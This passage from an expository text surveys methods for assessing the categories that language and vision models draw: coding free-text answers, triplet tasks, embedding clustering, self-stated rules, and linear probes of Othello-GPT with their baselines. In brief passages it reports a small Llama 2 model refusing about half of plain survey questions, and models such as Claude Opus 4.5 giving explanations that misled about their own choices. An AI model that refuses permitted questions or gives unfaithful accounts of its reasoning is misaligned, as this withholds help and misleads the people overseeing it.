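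Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared models' recorded letters with their written answers on 414 questions from American opinion surveys. They asked six models each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. To sort the written answers, they labelled 2,070 examples by hand and trained a classifier on some of them. The classifier sorted 99% of the test examples correctly. The recorded letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest.

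Refusals explain part of this. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer about half of the questions, so the first-token method recorded opinions that a user wouldn't have seen. The prompt also had an effect. When Wang and colleagues showed the largest model a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under an instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

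*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the questions. These are old models, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger ones, but the problem persists. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a very small model on pages from individual people's search histories. These copies did no better than chance on four-option control questions when judged by option letters, but their accuracy was between 70% and 72% when the researchers instead scored how probable the text of each option was.

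Written answers aren't always better. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting models to predict how particular people had answered political surveys, using 32 million generated answers. The methods included reading first-token probabilities, restricting the model to the valid options, and letting it write freely before sorting the text. Restricting the model predicted people's answers slightly better than sorting free text on three of the four surveys, and slightly worse on the fourth. For the largest models, both methods gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers changed the format or order of the options, with kappa scores of 0.74 and 0.76, compared with 0.27 for first-token probabilities.

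Ahnert and colleagues wanted to predict people's answers, and forcing the model to choose between options suits that purpose because the people had to choose too. An assessor who wants to know which distinctions a model draws without being given options has more reason to use free text, though the assessor must then sort the responses.

### Sorting answers into a ready-made taxonomy

In what researchers call "coding", a coder reads each answer and assigns it to a category from a codebook. When there are thousands of answers, the coder is now often another language model. The categories come from whoever wrote the codebook. Chlapanis and colleagues, for example, took their four groups from a study of how people understand abstract words. Every property had to go into one of these groups, whether or not the model being tested made those distinctions.

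The choice of coder can matter as much as the codebook. Chlapanis and colleagues tested six models as coders on 2,077 properties that an expert had already sorted. These are three of them:

| Coder | Kappa with the expert | Sensory and movement properties it recognised | Verbal associations it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.492 | 55.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.486 | 87.5% | 48.6% |
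| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.505 | 66.2% | 67.1% |

The first two coders have almost the same kappa but make opposite kinds of mistakes. Using GPT-5 mini as the coder would have made the tested models seem to rely much more on the senses and much less on verbal associations, which was one of the main points at issue. Chlapanis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose errors were more balanced. When they recoded three models' answers by hand, the average correlation with people changed by only about 0.014, which is better evidence for their result than the kappa score.

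Chetvergov and colleagues saw even larger differences when they ran five automatic scoring methods on the same free answers. One method found more than one value in 0.3% of the answers, and another found more than one in 95.7%. When people annotated 200 answers, the second method came closest to the majority's annotations. So most of the answers may well have mixed several values, which a method that usually reports only one would miss.

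Using several coders can reduce individual biases. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, uses a Western, a Middle Eastern and a Chinese model as coders, and counts an answer as authoritarian only if all three agree. This reduces false alarms but misses more cases. If each coder independently recognised 90% of authoritarian answers, all three would agree on only about 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). *AuAu* records only which side an answer takes, because human annotators found its exact strength hard to judge.

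### A procedure for free text

An assessor can separate finding a distinction from testing it:

1. Write the same requests in several wordings and languages, and collect several replies to each.
2. Set aside the replies to half of the wordings. Read the others, and write down the distinctions they seem to draw, with a rule and examples for each.
3. Give the rules to at least two coders who work separately and don't know what the assessor expects. Have them code the replies that were set aside, with "both", "neither" and "refused" among the options.
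4. Measure how far the coders agree beyond chance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a rival set of rules on the same replies.

With ten wordings in each of four languages, and five replies to each prompt, there would be 200 replies, 100 in each half. Assessors should split them by wording because replies to the same prompt are often nearly identical, and a random split would put near-copies in both halves. Where possible, coders should read the replies in the original language. Persian pronouns don't mark gender, for example, so a translator who writes "he" or "she" adds a distinction that wasn't in the original.

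Suppose the replies are about trees, and the assessor thinks some treat a tree as a separate thing and others treat it as connected to other living things. Two coders sort the 100 replies as follows:

| | Coder B: separate | Coder B: connected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: separate | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Coder A: connected | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 replies, so the observed agreement is pₒ = 0.80. But both of them chose "separate" most of the time, so they would often have agreed by luck. If each had handed out the same number of codes at random, the expected agreement would be

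pₑ = 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.68.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

The coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 replies that at least one of them labelled "connected", which is much less impressive than 80%. The rule for "connected" probably needs rewriting, and the assessor should then test the new version on fresh replies.

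Suppose the coders use the rival scheme to judge whether a reply presents the tree as valuable for its use to people or for its own sake. Both coders choose "use" for 45 replies and "own sake" for 40. Coder A alone chooses "use" for 7, and coder B alone for 8. The observed agreement is 0.85, only slightly higher than before, but the expected agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.70. With 100 replies, the margins of error are roughly 0.24 for the first kappa and 0.14 for the second. The true margins are probably wider, because replies to the same wording tend to be alike.

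The rival scheme is easier to apply, but the model may not rely on it. Coders could sort the same replies by whether they contain a number and agree almost perfectly, with a kappa close to 1, but that wouldn't show that the model divides the world into things with and without numbers. They could also apply "use" and "own sake" to a book by a forester who never thought in those terms. Agreement shows that different readers can recognise a distinction in a text, but the readers may be the only ones who make it. Two language models used as coders may also agree because they learned the same habits from similar training data.

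The distinction may also come from the requests. If the replies about use all answered questions about fruit trees, the coders may have sorted the questions without realising it. The assessor can check by comparing replies to the same request, or by changing only the kind of tree in the request.

A better test uses cases where different category schemes predict different advice. One such case is a dead tree deep in a forest, of no use to people but full of fungi and beetles. If the model's advice depends on a tree's use to people, it should include little objection to removing the tree. If the advice depends on the tree's connections with other living things, it should recommend leaving the tree where it is. The assessor can then ask about many such trees in different wordings. If the replies consistently match one prediction, the model behaves as if it uses that scheme, at least for requests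 like these.

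## Asking a model to sort, compare or explain

An assessor can ask a model directly to compare things, sort them or state the rule behind its answers, instead of inferring its distinctions from advice about trees. The answers are short and easy to score, so a test can include thousands of them. But a direct question partly determines the answer. A model asked to sort things into two groups will usually produce two groups, even if it would not otherwise distinguish them.

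### Odd one out

In a triplet task, a person or a model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody has to name a category, and the third object affects which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large dataset of these choices made by people and gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk has more in common with wine than with a tomato.

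The dataset covers 1,854 objects, enough for about 1.06 billion triplets. People have judged about 4.7 million of these, and researchers use the answers to predict the rest. They give each object a weight on each of several dimensions. No weight can be negative, and most are at or near zero. The similarity of objects i and j is the sum, over all dimensions, of one object's weight times the other's:

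s(i, j) = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

The probability that someone pairs i with j and leaves out k is then

exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))].

A program starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Suppose it ended up with just two dimensions:

| Object | "Food" | "Drink" |
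|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 |
| Wine | 0 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2. If the third object is table, the other two similarities are zero, and the formula pairs tomato with milk 79% of the time. If the third object is wine, milk and wine have a similarity of 4, and the formula pairs tomato with milk only 12% of the time.

Researchers, not the program, name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* lists "red", "round" and "animal-related" among the human dimensions. It also points out that the fitting used only one picture per object, so the weights for "apple" may describe a red apple well but a green one badly.

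In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two systems the same 4.7 million triplets. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each system to match the 66 in the human data.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
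|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predicted (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects matched to the right one of 18 categories (chance is about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The scores in the second row are well below 100% because both systems, like people, sometimes changed their answer to the same triplet. Within that limit, the dimensions predict the choices well, so the choices weren't arbitrary. Some of the dimensions were narrower than the human ones. GPT-3.5's, for example, separated wild animals from livestock and frozen treats from hot drinks. GPT-3.5 had no dimension for a colour such as red, but it hadn't received any pictures. Du and colleagues report that its answers moved closer to people's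 when the descriptions covered what was in each photograph.

The 18 categories came from the object database, and they leave out 742 of the 1,854 objects. A program averaged the weights of known members of each category and assigned every other object to the nearest average. Its success shows that someone who already has these categories can recover them from the triplet choices, but not that either system divides objects into these 18 groups.

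The instructions also restrict what a triplet task can reveal. A prompt in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) tells models to focus on the object and ignore the background. This makes sense for a comparison with people, but it would discourage a system from showing that it groups wolves with snow. The number of objects can matter too. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), a model that had to choose between an odd shape and an odd colour favoured shape more strongly in sets of three than in larger sets, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

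### Where to cut

Weights on a dimension don't divide objects into categories until someone decides where to cut. Suppose a table has a weight of 0 on a "food" dimension, a spoon 1, milk 5 and a tomato 6. A cut between the spoon and the milk separates food from everything else, while a cut between the table and the spoon picks out things related to eating. The weights are compatible with either cut, or with none.

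A formula can choose the cut, but then someone has to choose a setting in the formula. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, score a grouping by

complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better. Complexity is how much an object's group reveals about which object it is, in bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an object and the centre of its group. The setting β determines how much distortion counts. For the four objects above, the scores are:

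| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 6.5 | **0.65** | 6.5 | 65 |
| Table and spoon; milk and tomato | 1 | 0.25 | 1.03 | **1.25** | 3.5 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The same four weights give one category, two or four, depending on β. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

The researchers compared models' categories with human ones by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, rather than by asking the models questions. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies. For each of more than 40 models, a program grouped the items' embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. The researchers scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

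Average agreement with people was about 0.45 for embeddings of words without any context, and about 0.55 at the layer where each model did best. Picking the best layer this way slightly inflates the scores. Size mattered less than one might expect, since BERT-large, a small older model, scored 0.60. But the embeddings poorly reflected how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but for most models the correlation between such ratings and how close an item's embedding was to that of the category's name was below 0.2.

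Asking the models might have given different results. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on 48 objects. Similarities from triplet answers correlated with those from activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that also processes images. Qwen2-VL's answers were much closer to people's judgements (a correlation of 0.70) than its activations were (0.42).

### Crowbars and crows

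The choice of mathematics can matter as much as the choice of cut. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) applied nine mathematical accounts of concepts to the same human categories. One, for example, groups nearby embeddings, and another groups words by their distance in WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's class names. Agreement with the human categories ranged from 25% to 83%, and the two highest scores came from methods trained on the human labels.

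The accounts differed most on "crowbar", which the human data lists as a carpenter's tool. Four put it with robins and sparrows. Others put it with guns and daggers, with stereos and televisions, or in a group of its own. Shani counts seven placements, though that total seems to include "bird" and "birds" as separate categories.

The four accounts that put "crowbar" with birds did so because the model splits the word into pieces, one of which is "crow", and averages the pieces to get the embedding for the whole word. That embedding's similarity to "crow" was 0.735, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while its similarity to other tools was at most 0.32. All four accounts used these embeddings, so their agreement amounts to one piece of evidence rather than four.

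These placements show that an assessor who reports "the model's categories" should name the data and the method that produced them. They don't show that one model has seven categories for crowbars, because some of the accounts used WordNet or people's lists of properties instead of a model. They also don't show that a model would call a crowbar a bird if asked.

### Sorting under invented names

In a sorting task, the model decides how to group the items. Linguists use such tasks to test whether language models recognise constructions (grammatical patterns that carry a meaning, such as "let alone"). The model gets the construction's name, an example and six more sentences, and has to pick the three that use the construction.

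Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, gave GPT-4 a version of this task in which all six sentences in a prompt came from a single ordinary construction, such as the passive, so there was nothing to find. They made up five construction names, including "the Pristine Exemplar construction" and "the Reverted Focus construction". They collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary constructions and ran 100 prompts for each combination of construction and invented name, with a different example each time.

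GPT-4 answered only a handful of times that none of the sentences matched. Dunn and Eida measured consistency by checking whether the same sentences kept ending up together. For instance, a pair of sentences placed in the same group twice and in different groups once scored 66%. The average scores were between 90% and 95%, whichever name the prompt used.

They then used GPT-4's choices to divide each set of 100 sentences into two clusters, but found no grammatical difference between the clusters. For example, both clusters of passives included a sentence about an arrest, one of a man returning to Malaysia and the other of an aide in Najaf. GPT-4 might have picked up a real distinction that linguists have missed, perhaps one from a particular dialect. But in one of the rare cases where it explained why nothing matched, its description of the supposed construction was partly nonsense and far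 too specific.

The consistency figures may be less impressive than they look. A set of 100 sentences contains 4,950 possible pairs, but 100 prompts with six sentences each include only 1,500. Under any one name, most pairs would therefore appear together once or not at all, and a pair that appears only once can't be sorted inconsistently. A random sorter might also score well, so it would have been a useful comparison.

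Even perfect consistency would show only that something about the sentences, or how the prompt presents them, determines the choice. Someone who always picked the three shortest sentences would be perfectly consistent without knowing any grammar. A linguist who believed in the Pristine Exemplar construction would have taken GPT-4's steady answers as confirmation.

A second experiment shows how easily this can happen. Dunn and Eida had a program split each set of sentences into two clusters using activations from a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B. They then trained a classifier on the same activations to tell the clusters apart. It scored between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, higher than the scores for telling real constructions apart. High scores were almost guaranteed, because the clustering program separates two clusters with a flat boundary and the classifier looks for that kind of boundary.

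### Stating the rule

If a model can accurately explain how it sorts items, assessors don't have to guess what a consistent sort is based on. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested the accuracy of such explanations with simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They showed models short strings of words labelled "True" or "False" and asked for the label of a new string. They then showed the models labelled strings again and asked for the rule.

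Some of the strings had small alterations, such as a misspelling, a word translated into Spanish or a change of capitals, to separate the intended rule from similar ones. If a model stated a different rule that described its own labels just as well, Sherburn and colleagues accepted it. These are the averages for each model's three best rules:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary strings | 99% | 100% |
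| Correct labels, altered strings | 90% | 93% |
| Picked the right rule from two options | 45% | 100% |
| Stated the rule in its own words | 7% | 72% |

GPT-3 could apply a rule almost perfectly and still do no better than chance at picking it from two options. After further training, it labelled over 90% of strings correctly for ten rules but never stated the rule correctly in 200 attempts. Training it on correct explanations of other rules hardly helped, and it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly. These are old models, and most of the work dates from 2023, but the results show that a model can follow a rule without being able to state it. People can have a milder version of this problem. Loo and colleagues note that in the human study behind their experiments, people's descriptions of their rules were often much less specific than the rules they seemed to follow.

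A correct statement of the rule doesn't prove that a model has described its own workings either. The labelled strings were in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them as any reader might. Sherburn and colleagues also point out that a model can match a rule on every test without following it. It could instead be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test includes. This is much the same problem as green and grue.

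More recent studies have had mixed results. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked a model to classify points on a plane and explain its rule, and drew the boundary the rule implied. In 6 of 20 tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the data. In 4, the predictions largely matched but the rule didn't, and in the other 10 neither did. Those 10 tasks are hard to interpret, because a rule that doesn't match the data could still correctly describe the model's mistakes.

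In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and Yang (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little and their answer stayed the same. An assessor therefore shouldn't rely on a model to say where one of its categories ends.

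*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what that model will do when the input changes. The explanations helped for every model tested, and those of the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model's choice contradicted its earlier explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

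*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can also change the answer being explained. Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to pick the odd one out first and explain afterwards, so the explanation at least could not influence the choice.

### Finishing a sentence

An assessor can also test for a category without asking about it, by checking which words a model assigns a high probability of coming next. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026), models received four members of an unnamed category, such as four sports. The probability of other members coming next then rose, and it rose more than the probability of words from outside the category. The models' activations depended a good deal on the order of the four words, so an assessor should average over several orders.

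Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models adjust what they associate with a category to suit the context. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. For each context, they measured

G = log P(target word) − log P(most probable word).

If "fast" has a probability of 2% and the most probable word has 10%, G is log(0.2), or about −1.6. A value of 0 means that "fast" is the most probable word. They used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, and counted how often G was higher in the context where it should be:

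| "Fast" should be more likely after | than after | Share of pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines are | Airplanes are | 82% for the smallest model, 50% for the largest |
| Airplanes are (or equally likely) | Red airplanes are | 71% for the smallest model, up to 96% for larger ones |
| Red airplanes are | Airplanes with broken engines are | 45% to 58% |
| Airplanes with broken engines are | Slow airplanes are | 10% to 24% |

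Larger models were better at ignoring an irrelevant colour but worse at responding to a helpful detail about the engine. Mun and colleagues suspect that the larger models had memorised the plain statement. The last row is far below the 50% expected by chance, and may partly reflect word association, since "slow" and "fast" often appear together. But the measure does reflect something of what models write, because it correlated at 0.88 with another model's judgements of whether the tested models' free text implied the feature.

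To see how training affects this, Mun and colleagues trained small models on stories about invented things called "pezzdens", which are fast, and "valins", which are poor. A model trained only on plain repetitions of these facts kept the association 90% of the time when an irrelevant detail appeared, but a context that should have strengthened the association did so only 3% of the time. With training on facts that depended on context, the model kept the association 35% of the time and strengthened it when it should have 62% of the time. An assessor who tested only "The pezzdens are" could miss this difference.

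### Checks on direct questions

To test whether a model has a stable category of "delivery" complaints at the shop described earlier, an assessor could give it an example and six complaints, and ask which ones belong. They could then repeat the request with the same example but a made-up name, such as "Corvane complaints". If the model picks the same complaints, it is probably relying on the example, and the result is little evidence of what it does with the word "delivery". The assessor should also try six complaints that are all about late parcels, and let the model choose any number of them, including none. If it still divides them into two groups, it would probably divide any set of complaints it was given.

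Repeated sorts should use the same six complaints each time, in a new order and with different examples. Changing the order shows whether the model just takes the first three. If the prompt asks for exactly three complaints, a random sorter would repeat its previous choice only 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to pick three out of six. The assessor can then check whether something trivial, such as length or the word "parcel", predicts the choices as well as "delivery" does.

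To test a rule that a model gives for its labels, the assessor should collect the labels in one conversation and ask for the rule in another. Someone who hasn't seen the labels then uses the rule to predict how the model will label new complaints, including some on which rival schemes disagree. It also helps to show the original labels to a different model and ask it to guess the rule. If the first model's rule predicts 36 of 40 new labels and the second model's guess predicts 35, the first model's explanation is useful, but the result doesn't suggest that the model has special access to its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can help models explain themselves better than other models can explain them.

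Assessors can also check the answers to one kind of question against the answers to another, as long as the two kinds don't share the same weakness. For example, an assessor could ask which of a crowbar, a crow and a hammer is the odd one out. If the model picks the crow, its answer follows the tool category even though its embedding of "crowbar" is close to those of birds. The assessor can then repeat the question with a picture of a crowbar, so that the "crow" in "crowbar" can't influence the answer.

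## Probing internal activations for a given set of categories

Many classifiers can't answer questions about their categories, and the models that can answer may be wrong. An assessor who can record a network's activations can instead train a probe to predict a category from them.

### How a linear probe works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing as a second learning task on top of a network that has already finished its own training. For a linear probe, the steps are:

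1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations at one layer. Write x for the list of numbers that the layer produces for one input.
2. Attach a label to each input, such as "has MSI" or "doesn't have MSI".
3. Set some of the inputs aside for testing.
4. Use the rest to fit a table of weights, W, with one row for each label. Multiplying the numbers in x by the weights in a row and adding up the results gives that label's raw score. Softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities, so the whole probe is softmax(Wx). Fitting changes W and leaves the network as it was.
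5. Count how often the most probable label is correct for the inputs set aside.
6. Repeat for other layers.

Each row of W is also a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving x in that direction raises the score for that row's label. A non-linear probe adds a small network between x and the scores, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

The network supplies x, but the assessor has to supply the labels in step 2. For MSI these come from laboratory tests of the tumours, and for Othello from a short program that replays the moves and works out what is on each square. A probe can only output the labels it was trained on, so a probe for MSI will never show that the network sorts slides by hospital, even if it does.

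### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues first probed Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of moves, with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" for each square. Their linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while their best non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong. The network seemed to encode the board, but not in a linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They had 3.5 million games for training the probes, which stopped improving after about 100,000 samples, and tested them on 1,000 other games. These are the results at the last layer they report:

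| Probe | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 74.4% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |

As a simplified example of why the labels matter, suppose one activation is 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for a disc that is yours, and another is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Disc | Player to move | Mine or yours | Whose turn |
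|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" from the first number, but it can't separate black from white. If it gives the two numbers weights a and b, the two black cases score a + b and −a − b, and the two white cases score a − b and b − a. Both pairs average zero, so no cut-off can put both black scores on one side and both white scores on the other. A non-linear probe can separate them by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

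The 74.4% fits this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and got the colour of discs right half the time would score about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5%.

Outputs alone couldn't show whether the network records discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours". The probe results support "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the network's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier moves, draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, which supports the same reading. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on networks trained on variants of the rules, including networks that learned several variants at once.

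To test whether the network uses this encoding, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partly played games and changed the colour of one disc in each. A program worked out which moves would be legal on the changed board. They then made the matching change to the activations at every layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the probe's direction for the new label and α sets the size of the change. If the changed board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out.

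| Change to the board | Errors with unchanged activations | Errors after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' earlier method adjusts the activations in many small steps, guided by a non-linear probe, and made 0.12 errors on the same colour changes. The network therefore uses its encoding of the board, and a single addition to the activations is enough to alter that encoding.

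The network may not rely only on the board state to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, the network could be using simpler clues. Yet adding the probe's directions late in the game still worked, leaving only 0.11 errors on average.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the network gets from the board to the moves. They described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well with short rules about which squares are "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular line of discs. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move that this line made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with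 0.76% when a different line made the same move legal. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but switching them off did not eliminate most moves.

### Is there a second copy of the board?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network encodes the board more than once. After layer 5, their linear probes for mine, yours and empty were 99.4% accurate. Two directions are enough to tell three labels apart, so for each square the researchers removed the probe's two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, and they concluded that the encoding is unique.

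This is good evidence against a second linear copy at that layer, but the test would miss a non-linear copy or one at another layer. The 33% accuracy is also puzzling, because always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data. Guessing gives 33% when the three labels are equally common, so either the test used similar numbers of each label or the second probe was a poor fit.

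A unique encoding can still have more than one description. A standard linear probe for the board has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, with nothing linking the direction for "B4 is mine" to the one for "B4 is yours". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square, another for each label, and a way of combining them. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Changing the activations using either probe brought move errors close to zero. Lee and colleagues could also calculate the ordinary probe's directions from the parts of theirs. An assessor who trained only ordinary probes would have seen no sign of this shared structure, because those probes cannot represent it.

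### The board and the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks partly grouped boards by their legal next moves when learning a new task. This is consistent with the probing results, because Nanda and colleagues showed what the network uses for its original task. Fine-tuning changes the network, and for the new task it can use anything its activations encode.

Othello-GPT's activations encode more than the state of the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on them to tell legal moves from illegal ones. Further probes distinguished three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, sandwiching no discs, and making a move open only to the opponent. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these categories, but a network learning a new task from 100 examples could pick up legality as easily as it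 could pick up the state of the board.

The order of the network's calculations may make legality easier to use. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, changed the board encoding at one layer at a time in their own copy of the network. The changes worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and failed from the sixth onward. They attribute this to the network assembling the board by the middle layers and then working out the legal moves from it. Since fine-tuning usually builds the new answer on the final layer, the legal moves may be more accessible there than the board. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

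Vafa and colleagues' own attempt to recover the board fits it, though. When they fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, many predictions had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. Even at 99.5% accuracy per square, about 27% of boards would have at least one wrong square if errors on different squares were independent (1 − 0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27).

### What is a good score?

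Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. The answer depends on how accurate the same probe could be if the activations did not encode the category.

One concern is that a probe may memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which Belinkov's review describes. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can only learn them by heart. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

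selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Suppose a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and learns the random labels with 70% accuracy, while a non-linear probe gets 97% and 92%. The non-linear probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so it may get much of its accuracy from memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective. Their check suits properties of words, which recur in many sentences, but is harder to apply to properties of whole sentences, because the same sentence rarely recurs.

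A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe on this network's activations predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative, since even random calculations pass on some information about the words in a review.

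The paper recommends running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and treating only the improvement over that copy as a finding. Li and colleagues had made this comparison for Othello-GPT. After the seventh layer, the error rates for black, white and empty were:

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Non-linear | 1.7% | 26.2% |

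Training the network barely improved the linear probe's accuracy but greatly improved the non-linear probe's. Nanda and colleagues report a much lower accuracy for their untrained network, about 35%. That is worse than always answering "empty", so Li and colleagues' comparison is more demanding.

An untrained network isn't always a strict enough standard, because a simple summary of the input may predict the category better. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, the accuracy that a declared set of simple inputs can reach, and a ceiling, the accuracy that the full input allows. The useful quantity is then

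(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, Garg's simple inputs record which player placed each disc but ignore later changes of colour. Using them to predict whether each square is black, white or empty gives a floor of 80% accuracy. The full list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is 100%. A linear probe for black, white and empty is 74% accurate, so it scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, which means it does worse than the simple inputs. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty recovers 92% of the gap between its own floor of 81% and the ceiling.

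Other well-known probes did less well against this standard. One published set predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. Garg found that a classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the conversations scored between 92% and 98%. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy on them can't show whether the chatbot encodes anything beyond the wording.

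Probes for whether a statement is true gave mixed results. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier using only the wording was at least 97% accurate, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence that it detects truth. But probes trained on number comparisons also reached 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier trained on the wording of the number comparisons was at chance. Testing a probe on a different kind of text can therefore be more informative than raising its score on the original kind.

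### Categories that are readable but hard to change

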